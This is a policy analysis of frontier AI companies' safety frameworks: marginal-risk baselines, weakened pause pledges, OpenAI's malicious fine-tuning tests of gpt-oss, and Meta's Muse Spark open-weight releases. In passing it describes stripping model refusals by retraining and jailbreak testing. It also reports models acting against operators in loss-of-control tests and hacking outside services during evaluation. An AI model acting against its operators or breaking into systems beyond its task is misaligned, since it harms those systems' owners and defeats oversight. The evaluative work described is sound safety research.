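Google DeepMind uses a fixed baseline for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the September 2025 version of its framework, which METR quotes, a model reaches the threshold if it adds expected harm over a "baseline without generative AI", so other companies' generative models aren't part of the baseline. Google DeepMind has been less careful with its threshold for automating AI research. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which compares successive versions of company frameworks, found that this threshold once referred to acceleration "from 2020–2024 rates" and now refers to "historical rates". If AI keeps speeding up research, those historical rates could come to include years when AI had already sped it up.

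Microsoft's 2025 framework partly considered marginal risk, since a model could get the lowest risk rating for these weapons if it gave only "information that is already publicly available". This is sensible for textbook chemistry, but it is unclear whether advice that anyone could get from a downloadable model would count as publicly available. Microsoft issued a new version in February 2026, so the wording may have changed.

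Anthropic's nearest equivalent to an availability clause concerns pausing development. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. This has little direct effect on open weights because Anthropic publishes none.

Amazon and xAI have expressed thresholds without comparing a model to its rivals. Amazon refers to capabilities that "could cause severe public safety risks". In December 2025 xAI made deployment conditional on a model being dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Zhu found that, six months later, xAI had replaced this numerical limit with a general statement that it would apply acceptance criteria with a margin of security.

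### How small increases add up

A hypothetical example shows why the choice of comparison matters. Suppose existing tools give an attacker a 1.0% chance of success, and every developer tolerates an increase of up to 0.4 percentage points. Three developers then publish models one after another.

| Stage | Attacker's chance | Increase over previous stage | Increase over starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
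| Existing tools | 1.0% | – | – |
| First release | 1.3% | 0.3 points: passes | 0.3 points: passes |
| Second release | 1.6% | 0.3 points: passes | 0.6 points: fails |
| Third release | 1.9% | 0.3 points: passes | 0.9 points: fails |

If each developer compares its model with the previous release, all three may publish, and the attacker's chance nearly doubles. This can continue indefinitely. After ten such releases the chance would be 4.0%, even though every developer had passed its own test. If they all compare their models with the starting point instead, the chance cannot exceed 1.4%.

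Lowering the tolerance to 0.2 points would rule out all three of these models, but developers could still reach 1.9% through a longer series of smaller steps.

The fixed comparison has a problem too, because it doesn't distinguish a duplicate of an available model from one that increases the danger further. Suppose a fourth model also gives the attacker a 1.9% chance. If attackers can already download the third model, the fourth adds no danger and withholding it would protect nobody. Yet it fails by the same margin as the third did.

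The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this gradual build-up of risk a "boiling frog" scenario. It proposes that companies or regulators set a stable limit on tolerable risk before they analyse marginal risk. In the example, that limit could be 1.4%. Developers could still measure the risk each release added, but no number of small additions would justify exceeding the limit.

### What the Commitments permit

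Paragraph II gives companies a good argument for marginal-risk clauses. It allows thresholds to take into account "other relevant risk factors" besides those it names. What attackers can already obtain is plausibly such a factor, since it affects how much additional harm a release would cause. The thresholds also concern risks "posed by a model or system", and a company can reasonably say that its model does not pose a risk that would exist without it.

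But a baseline that changes with every release fits the text badly. Paragraph IV refers to "pre-defined thresholds", so signatories are supposed to set their limits beforehand. A company that compares each model with whatever is available at the time has defined a method in advance, but not a level of risk. It can't say in 2026 how much danger it would accept in 2028, because that depends on what other companies release in between. Outsiders would also find it harder to tell whether a model had crossed the threshold, which should be possible under paragraph II. OpenAI's 2021 baseline and Google DeepMind's baseline without generative AI avoid most of these problems.

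Availability clauses are harder to defend. Under paragraph IV, a company may deploy a model only if it assesses that the residual risk would stay below its threshold, and the paragraph makes no exception for when a competitor behaves badly. A company doesn't need an exception to relax a safeguard if the remaining ones keep the risk below the threshold. Otherwise it has to raise the threshold. The preamble allows companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why, and OpenAI's promise to acknowledge any adjustment fits that requirement.

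Keeping OpenAI's promise not to increase overall risk does not by itself satisfy paragraph IV. The fourth model in the example leaves the attacker's overall chance at 1.9%, so releasing it would keep that promise. But if the company's threshold was 1.4%, the model would still exceed it unless the company first changed the threshold or adopted a different way of attributing the risk. The availability of similar models can be a reason for a company to revise its limits openly, but it does not excuse the company from the limits it already has.

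### The case for counting what is already available

The defence is strongest when a new model closely duplicates an old one. Withholding the duplicate does little to stop a competent attacker, who can download the original. Tse and colleagues say that a model that only replicates cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* also treats marginal risk as important for keeping restrictions proportionate to the danger.

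Withholding weights also gives up the usual benefits of open release for research and competition. If the existing open model came from a careless developer, users who might have switched to a safer model will stay with it. Meta made a version of this argument in 2025, saying that its approach avoided "over-ascribing risk based on the presence of a particular capability alone" and would not unduly hinder useful innovation (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

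It is difficult to show that two models are equivalent. Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. Similar scores on a general benchmark are weak evidence of equivalence, because one model may still be much better at the skill an attacker needs. The new model may also be easier to fine-tune, or small enough to run on hardware that more people own. Either difference could increase the risk even if the two models performed identically in a laboratory test.

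A similar model may be available only through a rival's filtered service, which does not give attackers the same help as downloadable weights and can be withdrawn. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release. Such an order could not have removed published weights from private computers. A company that points to a hosted rival should therefore count only the help attackers can get despite the rival's safeguards, and should not assume that access will last.

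### The case against

The main objection is that each release becomes the excuse for the next. In the example, the third developer can cite the second, which could have cited the first. The attacker's chance rises to 1.9% without anyone intending it or being clearly responsible for it.

Availability clauses also give companies a reason to wait. If five developers want to publish powerful models but their frameworks forbid going first, all five can follow once a sixth developer without a framework publishes one. In effect, the least careful developer decides for all of them, and it could be one that never joined the Commitments, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI.

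OpenAI wrote its condition about staying more protective than a rival "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", and the condition would help prevent one. If every developer had the same clause, none could relax its safeguards first, because each would need a less protective rival to justify doing so. But if a developer without the clause had very weak safeguards, the others could all weaken theirs to just above that level, and could weaken them further if that developer dropped its remaining safeguards.

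The objection is persuasive for models that add even a little to what is already available, but weak for close duplicates. A company that relies on availability should therefore have to show that its model is a close duplicate, by testing it and the available model for the same dangerous skills after fine-tuning both. The first developer to release weights at a new level of capability deserves the strictest scrutiny, because every later developer will use its model as a baseline. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend scaling safeguards to how close an open model comes to the most capable closed models, and requiring standardised evaluations for any release that equals them.

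### Have companies weakened their promises to pause alone?

Paragraph IV covers development as well as deployment, and a promise to stop developing a dangerous model is weaker if it applies only when competitors stop too. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached their red lines. It said some cited conditions that depended on competitors. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

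The finding is broadly right, but the four cases differ more than it suggests.

The evidence is clearest for Anthropic. Zhu counted 86 material changes between version 2.2 of its framework and version 3.0, published in February 2026. Of these, 56 weakened, removed or relocated an existing commitment and only four strengthened one. The rest were additions. Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening its unilateral commitments, but it did not mention that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

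OpenAI's 2025 framework requires it to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals do. But the framework's clause on rivals covers Critical systems as well as High ones. OpenAI could therefore lower the standard for those safeguards, which would make the halt easier to end.

Meta has weakened its wording without adding a condition about competitors. In 2025 it wrote that if it could not mitigate a critical risk, it would "stop development and implement the measures" listed in its table of thresholds. The 2026 version promises only to implement the measures. However, Meta still says it will continue developing such a model only once safeguards are in place and it has confirmed that they work. In 2025 it needed only to have "identified" adequate mitigations before resuming. In practice, the duty to stop may therefore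 be about as strong as before, although Meta states it less plainly.

The institute reports that Google DeepMind "effectively voided" the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. That may be too strong, because in December 2025 METR still listed version 3.0 of the framework among those with conditions for halting both development and deployment. Google DeepMind revised the framework again in April 2026, and Zhu found that ten of the changes strengthened existing commitments and six weakened them. These counts don't settle the question, because a single weakened pause commitment could matter more than ten improvements elsewhere.

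Meta's 2026 framework has no provision for relaxing a requirement because of a competitor's conduct. Some of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers were therefore wrong to say that every developer allows itself to apply its framework less strictly if its rivals lack comparable rules.

Zhu found that, across seven companies, 75% of material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. The figure covers all kinds of commitments, not only those to pause. Most of the coding relied on Anthropic's Claude models, and there was no second human coder. The finding is good evidence of the overall trend but weaker evidence about any one company.

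For 64% of material changes to the frameworks, a reader could not tell from the company's own explanation what had changed and in which direction. Companies were more likely to be unclear about changes that weakened their frameworks than about changes that strengthened them. In March 2025, Meta replaced its framework with a different text under the same version number. The new text no longer covered models that matched the most advanced ones without surpassing them. Zhu found no published explanation for any of xAI's four revisions, which is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to give reasons for changes.

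The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development in 2026, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All of these statements are conditional on several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms they can verify. No company has committed to stop first. A coordinated pause would keep rivals from carrying on, but a signatory's duty to stop under paragraph IV does not depend on one.

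A few weeks after the institute published its findings, OpenAI slowed down without waiting for its rivals. In August 2026 it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for deployment. It also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold. It cited the early evidence about Astra's hacking ability and another model's break-in at Hugging Face.

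The pause was limited, as some training and testing of Astra continued under stricter security. OpenAI did not present it as an application of its rule on halting development. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework at the time, so both that rule and the clause on rivals could change.

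## How did OpenAI test its open-weight models before releasing them?

Before OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, it retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model stayed below the "High" threshold in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI documented the test in unusual detail, but it has not published the scores that would count as High.

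### From announcement to release

On 31 March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is planning on launching its first open-weight model in years* quotes his promise to evaluate it under the Preparedness Framework "like we would for any other model". He also promised extra work because people would modify the model after release. OpenAI therefore accepted from the start that its framework applied to publishing weights.

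OpenAI postponed the release twice, but cited safety only the second time. Altman attributed the first delay, announced in June, to unexpected research progress, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer*. On 11 July, a week before the new launch date, he wrote that OpenAI needed to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas", as quoted in BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. He added that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back".

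OpenAI released the models on 5 August, about three weeks later than it had planned in July. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single high-end graphics processor. The smaller, gpt-oss-20b, needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. It is unclear which safety tests OpenAI ran during the delay.

### Why retrain a model before publishing it?

In worst-case fine-tuning, which OpenAI calls "malicious fine-tuning", the developer modifies its own finished model as an attacker might. It trains the model to stop refusing requests, trains it further in a dangerous subject, gives it useful tools, and then measures what it can do.

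Testing a model as shipped mostly shows how it behaves if nobody alters it. That is useful for a hosted model but can be badly misleading for open weights, which users can retrain. One set of questions in OpenAI's tests covered the stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to releasing the agent. The published version of gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the expert baseline of 20%.

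*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI carried out the retraining. It notes that developers of earlier open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated possible harms by reporting how often the models refused unsafe requests.

### How OpenAI played the attacker

OpenAI imagined the attacker as a skilled team with good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in US dollars. The team could not have built a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but it could do a lot of further training on a published one.

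OpenAI first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

For biology, OpenAI then trained gpt-oss-120b to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including public biology question sets and data developed with outside experts. In early experiments, the model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so OpenAI used another of its models, o3, to insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

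To test hacking ability, OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. The model had a command line, standard attack tools and a browser that blocked sites containing the answers.

OpenAI did not run this test for self-improvement, the third risk area in its framework, because it considered the model far from the High threshold in that area and did not expect a little extra training to change that. It also retrained only the larger model, which is reasonable because the smaller one is weaker.

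### What the retrained model could do

The results were closer to the experts' in biology than in hacking. The table takes its baselines from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and the paper by Wallace and colleagues.

| Biology test | Expert baseline | Retrained gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions on creating a biological threat | 20% | Above |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 40% (average) | Above |
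| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge | 63% (80th percentile) and 80% (consensus) | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA: correcting errors in published protocols | 42% (median) and 54% (higher baseline) | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench: correcting errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

So the model could provide a great deal of relevant biological information but was worse than good experts at working out why an experiment had failed. All five tests are about biology, although OpenAI's risk category also includes chemical weapons.

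The main closed model for comparison was o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. Retrained gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on most of OpenAI's own biology tests, but the two nearly tied on the multiple-choice test. Wallace and colleagues, who used a near-final version of gpt-oss, put it one point ahead of o3. The model card, which covers the final version, puts o3 ahead, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports the gap as 1.2 points. SecureBio, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in as an outside tester, ran four more sets of biology questions, and the two models did about equally well on average.

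Retraining barely improved the model's hacking. The retrained model scored three points below o3 on professional capture-the-flag challenges, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention. OpenAI also built five simulated networks, and no model could complete an attack on any of them unaided.

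### Two reasons for going ahead

OpenAI's first argument was that the model was below the threshold, which is the argument that matters under paragraph IV of the Commitments. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after retraining with some of the best methods available.

The comparison with o3 is the weak point. METR (2025), which reviewed OpenAI's method, described o3 as close to the High threshold. o3 had beaten expert baselines on all of the four biology tests except ProtocolQA. OpenAI had also judged o3 as a hosted model, whose safeguards it could tighten later. A few weeks before the open-weight release, OpenAI had begun treating another model, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology.

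The second argument was that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to the retrained gpt-oss. OpenAI had not retrained the other models or given them the same tools, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could do with them.

If the first argument is right, OpenAI did not need the second argument or its availability clause. Even so, Wallace and colleagues gave the comparison with existing models more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do little about a model once its weights are public. This inference seems odd. If OpenAI cannot fix a mistake later, it has more reason to care about how dangerous the model is in absolute terms. The researchers partly acknowledge this and warn that small increases in risk can add up across releases.

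The second argument also became stronger during OpenAI's testing. At first the main open model for comparison was DeepSeek's R1-0528, and SecureBio found that retrained gpt-oss generally did better. Then Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 and Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with these too, and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do. OpenAI could not have made that comparison if it had released gpt-oss in June as planned.

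The exception was TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss beat the other open models by a statistically significant margin even before retraining. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release may have added a small amount of biological risk.

### What the outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI showed METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang an early draft of the method and results from a trial on a different model, o4-mini. The reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 of them as high urgency. OpenAI says it acted on 11, including nine of the high-urgency ones. For example, it added training data on debugging protocols and created TroubleshootingBench to make the result depend less on ProtocolQA.

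OpenAI lists three high-urgency recommendations that it did not adopt:

- **More attempts per question.** A reviewer wanted OpenAI to let the model produce several answers and choose the best in every evaluation. OpenAI had tried this in part and expected little gain from repeating everything.
- **Dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds.** The reviewer thought it covered real laboratory problems poorly. OpenAI replied that the test picked up something the others missed.
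- **A different comparison with closed models.** The proposal was to measure how far an open model could fill the gaps left when a closed model refuses. OpenAI said that closed models rarely refused these mostly harmless test questions, so the result would reveal little.

The decision to keep ProtocolQA was probably the most important. It was the only test in METR's comparison on which o3 had not beaten the experts, so removing it would have made it harder to argue that either o3 or gpt-oss was below High. But dropping it for being imperfect would have been a mistake if, as OpenAI argued, no other test measured the same skill as well as it did.

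METR and OpenAI also disagree about whether OpenAI fully adopted METR's recommendation to set clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI lists this among the changes it made, but METR considers it only partially addressed. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. This is the most serious gap in the case for release, because outsiders can see that gpt-oss fell short of experts on two tests but can't check whether it also fell short of OpenAI's thresholds.

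The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to a confidential draft, but it says its conclusions did not change.

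### What the test could miss

A developer that finds no dangerous ability after retraining has shown only that its own team could not produce one with the time, data and tools it used. OpenAI had some real advantages over most attackers, including training methods that few others had in 2025. It also imagined an attacker with a generous, seven-figure budget. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA's H100 processors, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed $2 an hour, so the imagined budget is in the same range as the cost of the original training run. But OpenAI left estimates of the retraining cost for later, and the attacker's imagined budget does not show what the company spent.

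The test also left out better-resourced groups. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights. An attacker who started from that version would need far less money or expertise. OpenAI treated this scenario as out of scope, although retraining a model and publishing the new weights is a fairly ordinary way to use open models.

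The training data also had gaps. Wallace and colleagues had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and they did not try to restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training. They found a hint that restoring some of the biology material would not help much. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, yet the two models did about equally well on biology tests. Halving the datasets therefore does not seem to have made gpt-oss much safer.

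People can also improve a model without retraining it. Many of the model's hacking failures came from general problems, such as managing its time badly, misusing its tools or giving up on promising approaches. Better software around the model could correct some of these. The alternatives OpenAI tried improved hacking performance by at most four percentage points, but its tools were basic. Tse and colleagues argue that a worst-case analysis should cover every change a downloader could make, including merging the model with another one or editing its weights directly, whereas OpenAI concentrated on reinforcement learning.

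Most of the tests also used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous work. Correcting a protocol is a plausible bottleneck in making a pathogen, but a model's score on protocol questions does not directly measure how much it would help a novice.

These limits matter less for gpt-oss now than they did in 2025, because an attacker with a better training method in late 2026 would probably apply it to a newer and stronger open model. They still matter for the first developer to publish a model at a new level of capability, because people will spend the next months trying to improve that model.

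Even with these gaps, the test is much more informative than refusal rates. It would have been stronger if OpenAI had published its thresholds beforehand and left a larger margin below them to allow for later improvements.

### Has anyone repeated the test?

OpenAI has since published at least two more open-weight models. In October 2025, it released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes, according to its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025). Both are versions of gpt-oss that OpenAI trained further to label content using a policy the user supplies.

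It is unclear whether OpenAI repeated the worst-case fine-tuning for the versions of gpt-oss it trained to classify content. There was less need to, because an attacker could already retrain the original gpt-oss, and training a model to classify content seems unlikely to teach it much about pathogens. A short check would still have been worthwhile.

Among the other signatories, Meta has committed most firmly to using the method, in its 2026 framework. Z.AI endorsed it less directly, in its guidance with Concordia AI. That guidance came after Z.AI had published GLM-5.3, whose model card contains no results from the method. Z.AI will have an early chance to apply the guidance when it releases the GLM-5.4 weights, as it plans to do.

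## Why did Meta withhold Muse Spark's weights and then release a later version?

Business reasons probably explain both decisions better than Meta's safety framework does, although the framework gave Meta a good reason to keep the first version closed. Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its weights. From its tests, Meta could not rule out that a version without safeguards would substantially help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In October, Meta published the weights of version 1.2 and said they met its thresholds for release. It did not explain in the announcement how a model from this family had become safe enough to give to people who could retrain it.

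### From Llama 3.1 to Zuckerberg's change of tone

Meta was already a leading publisher of model weights when it signed the Commitments in May 2024. Two months later it released Llama 3.1 405B. Meta did not yet have a framework, and the deadline for publishing one was more than six months away, so outsiders had no published threshold to compare the model with.

Releasing its models openly cost Meta little at the time because it makes most of its money from advertising, whereas companies such as OpenAI sell access to their models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in 2024 that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue", as quoted in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*.

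The framework that Meta published in February 2025 to fulfil the Commitments did not change this policy, and two months later Meta released the weights of Llama 4. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a critical summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the framework's threshold for cyberattacks very high and its planned mitigations unpromising.

Zuckerberg became more cautious about openness that summer, writing that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open. In June 2025 Meta also invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and moved its AI work into a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* points out that closed models give a company more control over how it makes money from them,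 and that Zuckerberg had defended openness before Meta felt it was falling behind.

### Muse Spark before and after safeguards

In April 2026, Meta put Muse Spark, the new unit's first model, into its Meta AI assistant. Outside developers could not download the model, and at first only a few could use it through a private API preview. *Life After Llama*, a DeepLearning.AI article, called the move away from open weights "a significant loss for the developer community".

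Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, rates the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. Meta chose this rating as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model would substantially contribute to an attack. The model scored substantially above human experts on biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Meta also found direct evidence of abilities that could help someone acquire, produce or release a harmful agent.

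Meta then added three kinds of safeguard: refusals on dangerous topics, systems to detect and deter people who kept trying, and long-term monitoring of possible attackers. With these safeguards, the system refused or answered safely 98% of the time on BioTIER, a biological weapons test, against a target of 80% in Meta's framework. Meta concluded that the residual risk was "moderate or lower" and approved the launch. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* reaches the same conclusion about a version that reasons for longer.

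Meta rated the first version's hacking and loss-of-control risks "moderate or lower" even without safeguards. But in one set of loss-of-control tests, which measured whether the model would act against its operators' interests, it took harmful actions 47.7% of the time. That is close to the 50% that Meta's framework gives as an example of the highest rate it would accept.

In July Meta released version 1.1 and opened its API to developers. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) keeps the high rating for chemical and biological risk and adds hacking as a second area in which Meta could not rule out high risk. The new version solved 92.9% of the hacking challenges in Cybench on the first attempt, up from 65.4%. It did far worse on more realistic tests, scoring 0.5% on one set of simulated attacks.

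| Version | Who could use it | Chemical and biological risk before safeguards | Hacking risk before safeguards | Meta's conclusion after safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark (April 2026) | Users of Meta AI | High | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (July 2026) | Users of Meta AI and the API | High | High not ruled out | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark Open, based on 1.2 (October 2026) | Anyone who downloads the weights | Not given in the announcement | Not given in the announcement | Met the thresholds for release |

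### What the April tests left out

The April report could not have justified publishing the weights. In section 1.3, Meta says it did not test "malicious fine-tuning scenarios" because it assumed users would not have the weights. Meta did test a "helpful-only" version that had not been trained to refuse, which gives some idea of what an attacker could get by removing the refusals. But it did not report training the model further in biology to see how much more dangerous it could become, a test its framework requires before an open release.

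Meta also postponed part of the biological assessment. It focused on whether the model could help people make known agents, because it considered this the most relevant risk for a chatbot with no API. It thought the model might also help a well-resourced group develop a new biological weapon, but put off fully assessing that danger until a future deployment called for it. An open release would surely call for it, because a well-resourced group could retrain the model privately and use it for months without Meta noticing.

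The safeguards were also a poor fit for open weights, because two of the three depended on Meta running the model itself. The third, the model's trained refusals, is part of the released weights, and Meta improved it considerably between April and July. On StrongREJECT, a test of attempts to talk a model into breaking content rules, the success rate fell from 25.2% to 0.5% without any filters around the model. That is an impressive result against people who can only send prompts, but it is little evidence of how well the refusals would hold up against people who can retrain the model.

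In May 2026 Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, reportedly said that Muse Spark was not suitable for open sourcing. He was right given the testing Meta had done, because its own framework would have required more work before it could publish the weights.

### The promise of August 2026

Three months later, on 10 August, Meta published the weights of the small model Muse Glimmer and said it would also release those of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. The same day, Zuckerberg released an essay called "The Future is for Everyone", arguing that a few companies or governments should not control powerful AI. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that the Muse Spark 1.2 weights would follow "in the next few weeks", and eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* gave a similar timetable.

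Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would resume releasing "some open source models", according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*.

Much of Zuckerberg's argument concerned China. In *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, Nolan (2026) quotes him as saying that the goal should be for American open models "to be the best globally". He did not think restricting access to foreign models would work, and wanted the US government to remove obstacles for American developers instead. Nolan suggests that Meta was also trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

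If Meta had not yet finished testing the model for open release, the promise made it harder to change its mind, because it had already told the public, its investors and the government that it would publish the model. Meta could have avoided this by making the promise conditional on the test results.

The release took more than nine weeks. In early September Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 without having decided whether to publish its weights, but it still planned to publish those of 1.2, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. The article also reports that Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an outside service during testing, and mostly blames a testing supplier that had left evaluation environments online with safeguards disabled. Meta may have used the extra weeks for safety work, or to prepare the software and its hosting partners.

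### How did the open weights pass?

Meta published the weights on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Two high-end Apple desktop computers can run it. The licence has commercial terms but lets many developers use the model for free.

In the announcement, Meta names one safety change, "additional safety post-training". Post-training is the stage when developers shape how a model behaves, after it has learned from a large body of text. Meta says it added this training because open weights raise particular concerns, and that the results "demonstrate strong safeguards". It also says it evaluated the model for the most severe risks and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release".

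The public evidence for that conclusion was incomplete on the day of release. Meta referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon". In the announcement, Meta does not give the model's risk level before safeguards, say whether it retrained the model to make it more dangerous, or explain what the additional training changed. People had already downloaded the weights before anyone could read the full report on Muse Spark Open.

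Extra safety training by itself is a weak explanation for the later release, because retraining can remove it. OpenAI, for example, used reinforcement learning to strip the refusals from gpt-oss. Meta even helps users retrain its model for legitimate purposes. According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), the release came with support for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A skilled attacker could retrain the model without these tools, but they make retraining an expected use, so Meta's safeguards have to keep working afterward.

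Meta's April framework rules out external deployment of a model that is at high risk before safeguards, unless there is "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards can withstand attack. Section 3.3.1 also presumes that a model with only minor changes has the same risk level as the model it came from and needs at least equivalent safeguards. If version 1.2 was a minor update of 1.1, it was therefore presumed to be at high risk before safeguards, and Meta could not apply the same monitoring to published weights.

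Meta could still have had a sound case. It gave the earlier high ratings because it could not rule out serious danger, and more realistic tests might have shown the danger was smaller than it feared. For instance, an uplift study could find that a model that answers written questions well gives novices little practical help.

Meta could also have compared the model with open models that people could already download. In April it tested Muse Spark against three such models, labelled A, B and C, on tasks it considered bottlenecks for a real attack.

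| Type of task | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring, producing and delivering chemical agents | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Acquiring, producing and delivering biological agents | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Model A did better than Muse Spark on the biological tasks, equally well on those about carrying out an attack, and worse on the chemical ones. So at least one open model gave much of the same help before Meta published anything. By August a stronger open model was also available, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which scored the same as Muse Spark 1.2 on Artificial Analysis' general index.

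The comparison also favours Meta on hacking. Meta reports that version 1.1 solved 0.8% of the tasks in ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can develop working attacks. GLM-5.3, whose weights came out in August, solved about 15% in Z.AI's own tests. The two companies may have run the test differently, and version 1.2 was probably better than 1.1, but the gap is large.

Such comparisons have limited weight under Meta's April framework, though. Meta reports results from comparable models as context, but it judges its hacking scenarios against the cost and time an attack would take without frontier AI. The comparisons would also be a weak defence under the Commitments if the model exceeded a threshold Meta had set in advance.

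The thresholds may also have changed. Meta says it evaluated Muse Spark Open under its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", whereas in July it was still using the "Advanced AI Scaling Framework". A new name doesn't necessarily mean new limits, but anyone checking the October decision should use the later document and compare its chemical and biological risk thresholds with those from April.

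More realistic testing would support Meta's conclusion better than extra refusal training or comparisons with other open models. To show that the weights were safe enough, Meta would need to publish the assessment of new biological weapons that it had postponed in April, along with results showing how the model performed in biology and hacking after serious retraining and how often it still refused.

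### Who approves a release?

Wang had a leading role in both the safety decision and the product. As chief AI officer, he had to approve each deployment and helped assign the model's risk level. He also presented Meta's new models to the press and compared them with those of its rivals. Someone in that position can make careful decisions but has strong reasons to want a model released on time.

The April framework gives Meta's board a general role. Meta says its directors oversee "product and regulatory compliance", and a separate internal team periodically reviews how the company manages risk. The framework does not require the board to vote on a release, nor does it give the board an explicit right to stop one. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open doesn't mention a board decision.

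The case for giving Meta's directors a formal say in releases is strongest for open weights, because Meta publishes the weights of a large model only occasionally and can't take them back. Directors can't examine every chatbot update, and don't need to, because Meta can withdraw a bad one. The board would be a much better check if it saw the test results before release, with a recommendation from someone not responsible for the product, than if it reviewed compliance afterwards.

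### Why Muse Wonder stayed closed

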